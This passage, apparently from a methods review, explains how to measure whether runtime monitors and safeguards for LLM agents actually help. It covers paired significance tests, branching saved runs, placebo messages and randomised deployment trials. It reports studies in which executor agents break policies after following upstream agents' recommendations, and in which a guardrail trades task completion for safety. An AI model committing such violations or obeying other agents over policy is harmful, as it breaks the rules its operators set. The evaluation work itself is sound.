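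| Agent's model | One unaided run | Ideal intervention | Better of two runs | Failures recovered by ideal intervention | Failures recovered by second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 11% | 31% |

The last column measures spontaneous recovery only if both runs were unaided, which they almost certainly were. The ideal intervention keeps every untreated success and adds the tasks that succeeded only with the critic, so it is equivalent to taking the better of one untreated and one treated run for each task. If the best-of-two figure had used that pair, it would have been 64.7% for Qwen-3-8B, not 68.0%. Elsewhere the paper describes choosing between runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws.

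Running the task again with no intervention therefore recovered 26% of Qwen-3-8B's failures, compared with an ideal figure of 18% for the critic, which excludes all its disruptions. An evaluator who saw only the ideal figure might credit the critic with all of those recoveries.

The counts for individual tasks support the same conclusion. In one set of 100 questions, the paper reports 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B. The best-of-two figure implies that two unaided runs would produce about 11 of each, so these totals give no sign that any of the 7 recoveries was a true rescue. However, the treated and untreated runs shared random seeds, which may have kept some of them identical until the critic first acted. Chance would then account for fewer flips. A null comparison with the same seeds would show how many to expect. The conclusion is clearer for MiniMax-M2.1, because chance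 flips in both directions can't produce a 26-point drop.

When the safeguard restarts the agent, a plain restart makes a good control. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor stops coding runs that seem likely to fail, and the agent begins again with a fresh budget and access to its earlier edits. The control is a "cold" restart, which discards the edits. Across 100 tasks with five runs each, Zhang and Chang report success rates of 66.6% with no monitor, 66.8% with cold restarts and 71.8% with the edits kept. Restarting alone gained almost nothing, probably because the monitor also stopped some runs that would have succeeded. The five-point difference between the two kinds of restart came from the saved edits.

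A safeguard that leaves successful runs alone avoids most of these difficulties. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes fixed checks, such as recomputing a total from the data the agent received. Over 120 runs, the checks raised success from 52% to 73%, with 25 recoveries. They never flagged a run that was already correct, so there were no disruptions (*D* = 0) and every recovery was a net gain. Attributing all 25 recoveries to the checks' feedback would still require a comparison with plain retries of the same flagged runs.

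### Tests for paired outcomes

When every task has been run once in each arm, the standard test that uses the pairing is McNemar's test. It ignores tasks that ended the same way in both arms, since they don't show which arm is better. Let *b* be the number of tasks that succeeded only with the monitor and *c* the number that succeeded only without it. If the monitor has no effect, each of these *b* + *c* tasks is equally likely to have gone either way. The exact p-value is the chance that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the data did. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* uses the same calculation under the name "sign test".

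Qwen-3-8B had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, which gives a p-value of 0.48, so a critic with no effect could easily produce a split like this. When Lewis tested a package of loop warnings and trimmed tool output, 34 tasks succeeded only with the package and 5 only without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

Random disagreement doesn't bias the test, but it makes real effects harder to detect. Ten recoveries against two disruptions give a p-value of 0.04, while 28 against 20 give 0.31, although the net gain is eight tasks in both cases. Using McNemar's test, Bounite and Iklassov found a difference in 3 of 52 pairs of runs of the same agent, close to the one in 20 expected by chance.

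Repeating each task in both arms reduces the noise, but McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to the pooled runs because attempts at the same task aren't independent. Counting them separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The usual solution is to average the attempts on each task within each arm, then take the difference between the two averages. If the monitor has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A sign-flip test therefore reverses the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference across tasks is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

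*FIRE* (2026), which works this way with two attempts per task, also estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. In its main comparison, on only 14 tasks, the interval excluded zero but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.061. *FIRE* reports both results rather than only the more favourable one. Zhang and Chang found that only 14 of the 33 comparisons in their collection that measured complete tasks came with an interval or test for the difference itself.

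Bounite and Iklassov measured how much repeated runs help in detecting a defence's effect. They took 12 runs of an undefended agent, split them at random into two arms of six, and made a random set of attacks fail in one arm to imitate a defence of known strength. When the imitation defence lowered the attack success rate by 3 points, McNemar's test on a single run per arm detected the effect in 29.5% of trials, and a test using all six runs per arm detected it in every trial. For a 2-point effect, the detection rates were 12.8% and 74.5%.

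The number of repeats needed depends on how much the overall score varies between identical runs. If its standard deviation is σ and the effect to be detected is Δ, then Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of full runs per arm as

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²,

with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before. On their 500 coding tasks, σ was typically 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point effect takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark in each arm, and a 1-point effect takes 36. Those repeats give a more precise answer for the 500 tasks tested, but they can't show whether the effect would be the same on different tasks, which requires a larger and more varied set.

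Adding more runs also can't correct for conditions that differ between the arms. The unmonitored control runs that revealed the worse-than-chance monitor took place two days after the monitored runs, and a hosted model or service could have changed in that time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reduces that risk by mixing the arms in a single queue, so that both run on the same machine, under the same load and at the same time of day.

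## Branching one run into treated and untreated continuations

Two runs of the same task often diverge long before a monitor raises its first flag. An evaluator can remove those early differences by saving a single run at that flag and continuing it twice, once with the intervention and once without. Both continuations, or branches, start with the same error, which has been present for the same length of time.

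The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent with the monitor attached, and pause it when the monitor raises a flag.
2. Save everything the agent has read and written so far, along with its environment.
3. Restore the saved state twice. Deliver the intervention in one copy and withhold it in the other.
4. Let both copies continue with the same model, settings and remaining budget until they finish.
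5. Score both copies by the same rule, preferably with a grader that doesn't know which copy received the intervention.

The average difference in score, over many flags, estimates the effect of intervening when the monitor raises a flag.

### Restoring the saved state

The agent's context is easy to save because it is text, but the state of its environment is harder to save. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, specifies that its branches preserve both, including the user's messages, the agent's responses and the tools' outputs. A coding agent, for example, may have edited files and started programs that hold some of those files in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring only the files leaves a running program holding contents that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have since changed. *Planarian*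 (2026), a system for saving agent states, therefore combines a snapshot of the files with a checkpoint of the running programs.

An evaluator can also rebuild the state by repeating the recorded actions from the start. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated retailer's back office and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte before intervening.

Copies restored from the same snapshot can behave identically and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored five copies of each of 24 saved states from an environment whose tools failed at random, and had a fixed program continue from each copy. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of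 the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every mismatch.

An omission like this affects both branches, so comparing them may still be fair, but the untreated branch no longer shows what the original run would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how often a restored, unedited continuation matches the live run. Comparing only final grades isn't enough, because in their test the grades agreed in all 24 states despite the mismatches.

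A snapshot can't restore the outside world to its earlier state. In one replay in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests. Nobody can unsend an email, and a customer who has already answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time. Prices also change and login sessions expire between the original run and the branches.

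Evaluators therefore usually replace outside services with simulations or recorded replies. Recorded replies work only until a branch makes a request that the original run never made, and a successful intervention may well lead to such a request. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses simulated tools and does not cover real tools with side effects. With simulated tools, the measured effect depends partly on how closely the simulations resemble the real services.

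### Greedy and sampled continuations

If the agent uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token, and everything else is deterministic, the untreated branch repeats the original run. One continuation per branch then shows both potential outcomes for that state, and the evaluator can label the intervention a rescue, a disruption or neither. With sampled decoding, each continuation is one draw from many possible ones, and the effect is the difference between the probability of ending well from that state with the intervention and the probability without it.

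Greedy decoding is often not deterministic in practice, as the reruns in *WatchPoint* showed. Shah explains that this is partly because providers of hosted models process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes how numbers are rounded. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

Luan and colleagues measured the problem on 536 failed web tasks, each attempted by a team of agents at temperature zero. They rebuilt each run exactly up to the step they had marked as the failure, then let the agents continue. The same failure reappeared in 80.8% of continuations, and in 52.4% of cases it reappeared in all three continuations. Some of the other continuations failed in a different way, so the final outcome was probably more stable than these figures suggest.

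Restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the failure less often, 68.0% of the time. When runs that had originally succeeded were restarted, 85 of 162 attempts failed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, so a restart may have almost no text in common with the original run.

Greedy decoding also produces only one continuation from each state, while most operators want to know how often the agent recovers. If a deployed agent would recover from some state in 60% of its sampled continuations, a greedy test shows it either always recovering or always failing. Adding any text, whatever it says, can also switch the agent to a different path. Using the same random seed in both sampled branches doesn't solve this, because the random draws stop corresponding once the two texts differ.

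### Refreshing an out-of-date observation

Xiao and colleagues' household experiments are a fairly clean example of greedy branching. An agent built on Qwen3-14B carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a text-controlled household simulation. After a quarter of the actions, the researchers either left the agent's latest observation alone or replaced it with the one from two actions earlier, without changing the household itself. They then branched the run and, in one branch, had the software give the agent a new observation of the room, which they call a refresh. They checked that both branches had identical histories.

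| 106 tasks | Rescues | Disruptions | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct observation | 2 | 6 | −3.8 (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Out-of-date observation | 17 | 10 | +6.6 (−2.8 to 16.0) |

The refresh helped 10.4 points more when the observation was out of date (interval 0.0 to 20.8). In a second set of 100 tasks, Xiao and colleagues found a difference of only 4.0 points (−5.0 to 14.0). The direction makes sense, but the size is very uncertain.

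The paper also varies the delay between the bad observation and the refresh, using 93 tasks that the agent had completed in its original run. The difference between the two conditions was 14.0 points with no delay, 18.3 after one action, 15.1 after two and 14.0 after four. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so they are weak support for the paper's conclusion that timing matters. Selecting successful runs also affects the comparison, because with a correct observation the untreated branch repeats a known success, so the refresh can disrupt a run but never rescue one.

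A refresh might help because it gives the agent better information. To test this, Xiao and colleagues had the software perform the refresh but hid the result from the agent. In another variant, they asked the agent to replan without a refresh. These comparisons used 67 tasks.

| Intervention | Correct observation, no delay | Out-of-date observation, after four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | −8.96 points | +13.43 points |
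| Refresh with its content hidden | −5.97 points | +10.45 points |
| Replanning only | −14.93 points | +1.49 points |

The hidden refresh produced most of the gain, rescuing eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. On the 65 tasks where both could be carried out, the full refresh did 3.1 points better, with an interval from −4.6 to 10.8. The new information may therefore have contributed nothing or much of the gain. By that stage the agent had taken four more actions and seen their results, so the refresh may have given it little new information. An evaluator who tested only the full refresh would probably have attributed the entire gain to better information.

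The paired outcomes can also train a safeguard to choose when to act. Xiao and colleagues fitted three simple statistical models to predict whether an observation was wrong, whether the agent would succeed without a refresh, and whether it would succeed with one. Their policy refreshes only when an error and a failure both seem likely enough and the expected benefit outweighs the risk.

The policy was tested on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions: a correct observation, a missing one, and observations one and two actions old. The success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3.00 points (0.67 to 5.67), with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions. Nine of the rescues and both disruptions occurred when the observation was two actions old. The policy never intervened when the observation was correct.

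A simpler policy, which refreshed about as often but did so whenever an observation looked wrong, raised success by 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no disruptions. The 1-point difference between the policies could easily be chance. The overall gain depends on the test mix, in which three-quarters of the observations were faulty. The average gain on faulty observations was 4 points, so if only a tenth of runs contained one, the policy would raise overall success by about 0.4 points.

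### Sentry's 200 branched pairs

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used branching to test a monitor of the same name on an agent that samples its tokens. The monitor inspects the agent's latest action and its five most recent steps. If the action is invalid, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, the monitor prompts the agent to rewrite it. If the agent is looping, or acting on claims that its observations don't support, the monitor sends advice that draws on notes from earlier recoveries. The tests covered online shopping, web navigation, everyday apps and software repair, with Qwen3.5-9B as both the agent and the monitor.

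By Sentry's own log, the agent resolved 81.7% of 939 detected failures.

| Type of failure | How Sentry judges recovery | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid action | The environment accepts the corrected action | 92.6% |
| Looping or stalling | A model reviews the next ten steps | 64.0% |
| Unsupported reasoning | A model reviews the next ten steps | 70.2% |

Ji and colleagues then branched runs at 200 points where Sentry gave advice. At each point, one branch received the advice and the other continued without it. Neither branch received any further help.

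| | Unaided | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the failure within ten steps | 67 (33.5%) | 121 (60.5%) |
| Resolved it only in this branch | 12 | 66 |
| Achieved the higher final score | 25 | 74 |

The final scores were equal in the other 101 pairs. Advice raised local recovery by 27 points. The logged rate of 81.7% is 48 points above the unaided 33.5%, but the two rates cover different failures. The log includes invalid actions, whereas the branches tested only advice. The published rates imply that invalid actions made up between 51% and 62% of the 939 failures, and getting one corrected action accepted is much easier than making ten steps of good progress. There is also no untreated recovery rate for invalid actions, and an agent that received only the environment's error message might often have corrected the action itself.

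The final scores are stronger evidence than the recovery counts because they come from the benchmarks, not from Sentry. If advice had no effect, a split as uneven as 74 to 25 would occur about once in a million tests, though the evidence is weaker if several branch points came from the same task. Half the pairs tied, so resolving a local failure often made no difference to the final score.

Local recovery depends on verdicts from the same model that plays the agent. To check Sentry's judgements, two members of the research team labelled 200 excerpts without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with Sentry on whether the agent needed help in 86.0% of the excerpts, and on whether it had recovered in 81.8% of 99 cases where it had received advice. They judged 85.8% of 113 interventions helpful.

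None of those 99 cases was an unaided branch, so the judging model's accuracy on unaided branches is unknown. Equal error rates in both branches would make the effect look smaller. If the judge were wrong 18.2% of the time in each direction, a true gap of 42 points would appear as 27. If the judge were more lenient towards branches with advice, it could exaggerate the gap. This is possible because the judge is instructed to decide whether the intervention fixed the failure, which makes no sense for a branch that had no intervention.

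The gain also applies only to moments that Sentry had flagged. Ji and colleagues tested a version that gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not the agent seemed to need it. Its average shopping score was 0.136, compared with 0.170 for the unaided agent and 0.468 for the full system. On app tasks, it passed 23.7% of checks, compared with 25.6% unaided and 38.5% with the full system.

### How often two unaided branches disagree

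It is tempting to call the 66 failures resolved only with advice rescues, and the 12 resolved only without it disruptions. But the agent sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so some pairs would have differed by chance, as separate runs of a whole task do. Suppose that every saved state had the same 33.5% chance of unaided recovery. Two unaided branches would then disagree with probability

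2 × 0.335 × 0.665 = 44.6%.

That is about 89 of 200 pairs, with roughly 45 apparent rescues and 45 apparent disruptions from an intervention that did nothing.

If every state had a 33.5% chance of recovery unaided and a 60.5% chance with advice, about 107 pairs would have disagreed. Only 78 did, so some states must have been easier to recover from than others. Such differences reduce chance disagreement between branches from the same state. For example, if half the states never recovered and the other half recovered 67% of the time, the average would still be 33.5%, but two unaided branches would disagree in only 22% of pairs. A null comparison, with a second unaided branch from each state, would measure the actual rate of chance disagreement. The net gain of 54 recoveries doesn't depend on that rate.

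*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence on how much states differ in their chance of recovery, though for reasoning models rather than agents. The researchers had Qwen3 continue from points where its current answer was wrong. A single continuation recovered 26.6% of the time, and at least one of four recovered at 35.7% of the points. If every point had the same chance of recovery, the second figure would have been 71%. The two published rates imply that two continuations from the same point would disagree between 6% and 18% of the time, compared with 39% if all points were alike. Agents acting in a changeable environment may vary more.

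### Several continuations per branch

Evaluators should therefore run several continuations in each branch and compare success rates. If the chances of success at one state are *p*₀ without the intervention and *p*₁ with it, and each branch has *k* independent continuations, the standard error of the estimated effect is

√([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *k*).

At Sentry's average rates, that is 68 points with one continuation per branch, 30 with five and 15 with twenty. Five continuations are still too few to judge most individual states. An evaluator who wants only the average effect usually gets a better estimate by using the extra runs to test more states.

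Canale and Soulis tested whether models could repair 62 failed runs by replacing a single action, using five continuations per branch. The untreated branch kept the agent's original action. When they picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time, although they had chosen the runs because the agent failed those tasks repeatedly. The estimated effect of changing nothing was −0.6 points, close to the correct value of zero.

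Grok 4.7 proposed the most successful corrections, with 55.8% of the corrected continuations succeeding. Untreated branches from the steps it chose succeeded about 4.5% of the time, so the corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Using the 27.7% baseline measured at random steps would have given an estimate of 28 points, little more than half as large.

Evaluators can save some computing time by adding continuations only where the result is unclear. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms, starting with four continuations per saved state and increasing to sixteen when the robot's chance of success was near 50%. One robot model had 66 failed runs. By a deliberately cautious estimate, 14 of those runs had a saved point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it just carried on. The number of such runs rose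 to 33 when a scripted manoeuvre made the arm pause and retract before continuing. In other test conditions, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

### What branching leaves out

A test that branches only at flags can't measure the failures that the monitor misses. It includes false alarms if the evaluator keeps flagged runs that would have ended well. Canale and Soulis included such runs in a second test, where models supervised 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 good runs, but the agent usually finished the task anyway. To estimate what a more sensitive monitor would do, an evaluator would also have to branch where the current monitor raises no flag.

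Most branching tests measure a single intervention, but a working monitor may act many times. Sentry made 435 interventions across 77 web-navigation tasks, or nearly six per task. Repeated advice could help more than a single message would, or the agent could start to ignore it. An evaluator can measure the combined effect by leaving the monitor on in one branch and off in the other until the run ends. Branching at the first flag keeps earlier advice out of the "unaided" branch, whereas the context saved at a later flag may already contain some.

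A live user who has seen one branch can't go through the other without remembering the first, and may give up or take over when the agent stalls. Simulated users can go through both branches, but they may be more patient than real customers. Measuring how real users respond requires giving the intervention to some of them and withholding it from others.

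## Placebo messages and sham interventions

Two branches of a saved run differ only in the intervention, but an intervention has several parts. A loop warning adds text to what the agent reads, and it may also interrupt a plan, use an extra model call and give the agent another chance to choose an action. Comparing treated branches with untreated ones can show that the warning helped, but not which part of it helped. In Xiao and colleagues' household tasks, for instance, a refresh produced most of its gain even when the agent never saw the result.

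A sham intervention has the form of the real intervention but lacks the part thought to work, like a placebo pill in a drug trial. For a loop warning, the sham could be a message of the same length and format, sent at the same moment, that doesn't mention looping. A sham that consists only of text is often called a placebo message.

### The three-arm design

The evaluator compares runs with the real intervention, runs with the sham and runs with neither. If *R*, *S* and *N* are the success rates in those three arms, then

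*R* − *N* = (*R* − *S*) + (*S* − *N*).

The left side is the total effect. On the right, *R* − *S* is what the content adds for an agent that is interrupted either way, and *S* − *N* is the effect of the interruption alone. In the earlier 100-run example, 80% of runs ended well with the safeguard and 60% without it. If 75% ended well with a sham, the interruption would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points and the content for 5.

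An operator who switched off that warning would lose all 20 points, including the 15 that a sham message also produces. Those 15 points would not be evidence that the agent recovered because it learned it was looping. The operator could replace an expensive diagnosis with a fixed sentence and keep three-quarters of the gain.

Separating the effect of a message's content from the effect of its form takes many more runs. Using the earlier sample-size formula for independent arms, detecting a difference between 80% and 60% takes about 78 runs per arm, while detecting a difference between 80% and 75% takes about 1,090.

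*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used all three arms with models that write software tests. In the real arm, the model learned after each round which of its tests had caught which faulty programs. The placebo arm kept the number of faults caught but shuffled the links between tests and faults. In the third arm, the model wrote the same number of candidate tests with no feedback.

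Compared with no feedback, real feedback lowered the share of faulty programs caught by 6.1 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model and raised it by 2.7 for a Qwen3.5 model. The placebo, shuffled feedback, changed the share by similar amounts (−6.2 and +3.2 points), so the details of the feedback probably mattered little. Without the placebo, an evaluator would conclude that those details confused one model and helped the other. On 138 further tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.9) and 0.3 points (−1.4 to 2.0), so the details may have a small benefit. The placebo still showed the model roughly how well its tests were doing, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from that information.

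### Real, neutral and missing messages in SwarmSafe-Delta

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) applied the design to messages between agents. In each test, upstream agents send a message to an executor, which then takes a single action. Zhu generated the upstream messages once and kept them fixed. The executor received the real message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or no message. Fixed rules then scored its action in a benign version of the situation, where going straight ahead completes the task, and a risky version, where doing so breaks a policy.

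In the main tests, the executor could choose a safe action without the message. In a second set of tests, it needed the message to learn where to look up missing information. The tests used four models. The first two rows below come from teams of four agents.

| Tasks | Outcome | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message optional | Violations, risky world | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
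| Message optional | Success, benign world | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Message needed | Safe completion, risky world | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |

On the optional tasks, the real message raised violations by 20.3 points compared with no message (95% interval 18.2 to 22.4) and by 16.4 points compared with the placebo (13.1 to 19.5). The placebo alone therefore produced roughly a fifth of the increase. It also raised success in the benign world by 10 points, perhaps because receiving any message made the executor more likely to act, which would increase both violations and task success.

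A follow-up on 959 saved cases shows that the real messages had opposite effects depending on what the upstream agents recommended. In 713 cases, they recommended checking the prerequisites first, and the executor committed no violations with the real messages and 39 when Zhu replaced them with neutral text. In 219 cases, they recommended going straight ahead, and neutral text reduced violations from 218 to 21. Zhu ran this analysis after seeing earlier results, but the drop in the second group is far too large to be chance.

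The follow-up also shows why counting only the original violations can mislead. Masking the message's content removed 209 of the 218 original violations, an apparent success rate of 96%, but it introduced 31 violations in cases that had none, so the net reduction was 178.

The result reversed when the executor needed the message. The real message raised safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message (66.7 to 81.2) and by 66.7 points compared with the placebo. It also cut violations from 10% to zero. The 240 comparisons came from only 12 distinct pairs of tasks, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. Its size is less informative because Zhu designed these tasks so that the executor would need the message.

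### Two safeguards and two fresh resamples

Zhu then tested two safeguards on 192 of the saved cases. Both were instructions to the executor, one to treat recommendations as evidence without authority and the other to check prerequisites before acting. Each safeguard had its own control, for which Zhu reran the original prompt at about the same time instead of using the stored result.

| Added instruction | Change in violations (95% interval) | Change in benign success (95% interval) |
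|---|---|---|
| Treat recommendations as evidence only | −9.4 points (−13.5 to −5.7) | −17.7 points (−21.9 to −13.5) |
| Check prerequisites first | −8.9 points (−12.5 to −5.2) | −8.9 points (−13.5 to −4.2) |

The two control resamples used identical prompts, so any difference between them is due to chance. Zhu doesn't give their separate violation rates, but the executor's action varied in only 14 of the 192 cases (7.3%) across the older run and both resamples. The resamples' violation rates can therefore differ by at most 7.3 points, and the gap is probably much smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The safeguards prevented a net 18 and 17 violations, which chance variation of that size could not easily produce.

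Both safeguards had substantial drawbacks. If a tenth of real situations were risky, checking prerequisites would prevent about 0.9 violations but lose about 8 successful tasks per 100 cases.

Neither safeguard had a sham arm. The controls contained no extra instruction, so the 9.4-point and 8.9-point differences are total effects. An unrelated instruction of the same length might have produced part of them, as the neutral message did in the main experiment.

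### A placebo reminder for trading agents

*FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) studied whether trading agents keep to their original instructions over 200 simulated days. Its placebo test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a flat market. The agent had one of three investor profiles, each with a target share of the portfolio to hold in cash. In one arm the agent received its instructions only at the start, and in another it also got a short reminder at every step. The placebo arm replaced the reminder with a legal notice of similar length in the same position.

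The scores show the average gap between the agent's cash share and its target, so lower is better.

| Investor profile | No reminder | Placebo notice | Real reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |

The placebo made behaviour slightly worse for every profile (p = 0.041 over 15 matched pairs). The cautious agent, whose target was to hold everything in cash, held about 10% in cash on average with no reminder, 5% with the placebo and 27% with the real reminder. The aggressive agent's real reminder was to be decisive and chase big wins. It made the agent worse, in a market where no big wins were available.

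Safder and colleagues suggest that any text in that position may be slightly disruptive. The wording could also be responsible, because the notice calls the exercise a simulation with hypothetical portfolio values, which might make an agent less careful with the money. A second placebo without those phrases would help separate the two explanations.

The balanced profile shows why the untreated arm is still necessary. The real reminder improved the score by 0.060 compared with the placebo but by only 0.015 compared with no reminder. Most of its apparent advantage arose because the placebo lowered the score. With five runs per profile, even the direction of the smaller difference is uncertain.

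### When the safeguard also blocks actions

Many safeguards combine a message with an action, and a sham can replace one while keeping the other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a guardrail that predicts the consequences of each proposed action. If it predicts a violation, it blocks the action and returns an explanation, and the agent can revise its plan. In one condition, the researchers kept the decision to block but replaced the explanation with unrelated text. The table gives scores out of 100 for an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B.

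| Condition | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Guardrail with real explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Guardrail with unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Guardrail with reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

For this agent, the explanations seem not to have improved safety, but they helped the agent finish its work after a block. The 3.5-point difference in safety between real and unrelated explanations may be partly chance, since the unguarded agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three baselines. The 10.5-point loss in task completion is much larger than the variation between those baselines. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, unrelated text lowered both safety and task completion, so the explanations may have mattered for safety there.

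The guardrail with reversed predictions was designed to allow what it had classified as risky and block what it had classified as safe. It still scored highest on safety, because the agent completed so little that it had few opportunities to break a rule.

An evaluator can also keep an intervention's action and remove its text. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which covers the same critic as *The Intervention Paradox*, compared visible warnings with a silent version of the same intervention. Removing the text helped an agent built on Qwen-3-8B and hurt one built on GLM-4.7.

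### How to build a sham

The sham should occur whenever the real intervention would. If the evaluator delivers it at random moments instead, as in the tests of random triggers, the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of content.

The length of a message can have an effect of its own. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) measured how often one agent persuaded another, and found that real reasoning text succeeded 65.8% of the time and meaningless padding of the same length 62.3%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced earlier replies in a conversation with a neutral phrase, repeated to match the original word count. It also tested the phrase without repetition, so the effect of length can be separated from that of the missing content.

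Blank space is a poor filler for matching message length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of readable neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) had found losses both with blank space and with filler that the model could not attend to, and attributed them to length. The newer results suggest that unnatural filler is part of the cause.

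The sham should also have the same position, heading and apparent sender as the real message, and use the same resources. If a monitor normally calls a second model before sending advice, it should still make that call in the sham arm and discard the result. If the real warning uses up one of the agent's steps, the sham should too, because otherwise agents in the sham arm have more steps in which to recover unaided.

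Finally, a placebo message's wording must not contain a safety cue. "Please continue carefully" is a weak warning, and "this session is being monitored" may be a strong one. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a placebo reminder to test whether a warning against false patterns worked because of its content. For one task, the placebo included an instruction to read the scenario carefully, which could itself reduce errors. Researchers can catch such cues by showing the sham message to people who don't know its purpose and asking what they think it is meant to change.

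Testing several versions also guards against a bad choice of words. Zhu tried different neutral vocabularies on 192 cases, and violations were 18.8 points lower with each one than with the original messages, so the result is unlikely to depend on one odd phrase.

### Can a neutral message be inert?

Any text added to a language model's context can change its next action, so a placebo message may not be inactive in the way a sugar pill can be. Whether the change is large enough to matter depends on the model, the task and the format.

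In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how much different messages reduced four small models' tendency to switch actions between rounds of repeated two-player games. The figures are reductions in percentage points relative to no message, so negative values mean more switching.

| Added text | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
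|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real message from the other player | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Same unrelated text, formatted as the other player's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, the estimated effect of the real message's content is 5.5 points if the sham is plain unrelated text and 21.1 points if the sham looks like a message from the other player. For Granite, the real message was no better than no message but beat the formatted sham by 10.2 points, so a study that compared only the real message and the formatted sham would have reported a benefit that didn't exist.

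The formatted sham is the closer match, but the models may have reacted to the strangeness of a partner suddenly sending irrelevant text. A real message borrowed from another case would look more natural, though it may disturb the agent too little. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), one agent advised another on a question. Advice written for a different question changed fewer answers than the real advice in all seven sets of questions. An agent that changes its answer less often has fewer chances to correct it by luck.

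Even one word can act as a treatment. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors in models' own answers and then appended "Wait", which doesn't identify the error. Average accuracy rose from 18% to 80% on one set of maths problems and from 20% to 50% on another. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), by contrast, inserting "Wait" after correct steps changed no more values than inserting "Next". For the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, the value changed 3.8% of the time after either word. A sham message can therefore seem to have no effect on runs that are going well but still correct errors in others, so the evaluator should compare it with no message on the flagged runs.

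## Randomised trials in deployed systems

An operator can randomly assign live sessions to run with or without a safeguard. The two groups then start out alike on average, including in task difficulty and user habits, so a later difference between them comes from the safeguard or from chance. Meta ran such a trial of Wink, its monitor for coding agents. It also measured Wink in two other ways, and the three sets of results look contradictory at first.

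### Three measurements of Wink

Thousands of Meta's developers use the coding agent through a code editor extension. Nanda and colleagues studied hundreds of sessions that developers had marked as disliked and sorted the problems into three kinds. Specification drift means the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops. Tool-call failures occur when the agent keeps calling a tool incorrectly. A classifier then found at least one of these problems in about 29% of some 43,000 ordinary runs.

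Wink checks for the same problems while the agent works. Developers never see the corrections it sends, which helps a trial because they can't easily tell which group they are in.

| Measurement | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery within 15 steps, runs with one correction | – | 90.93% of 5,194 runs |
| Recovery within 15 steps, runs with several corrections | – | 79.07% of 5,360 runs |
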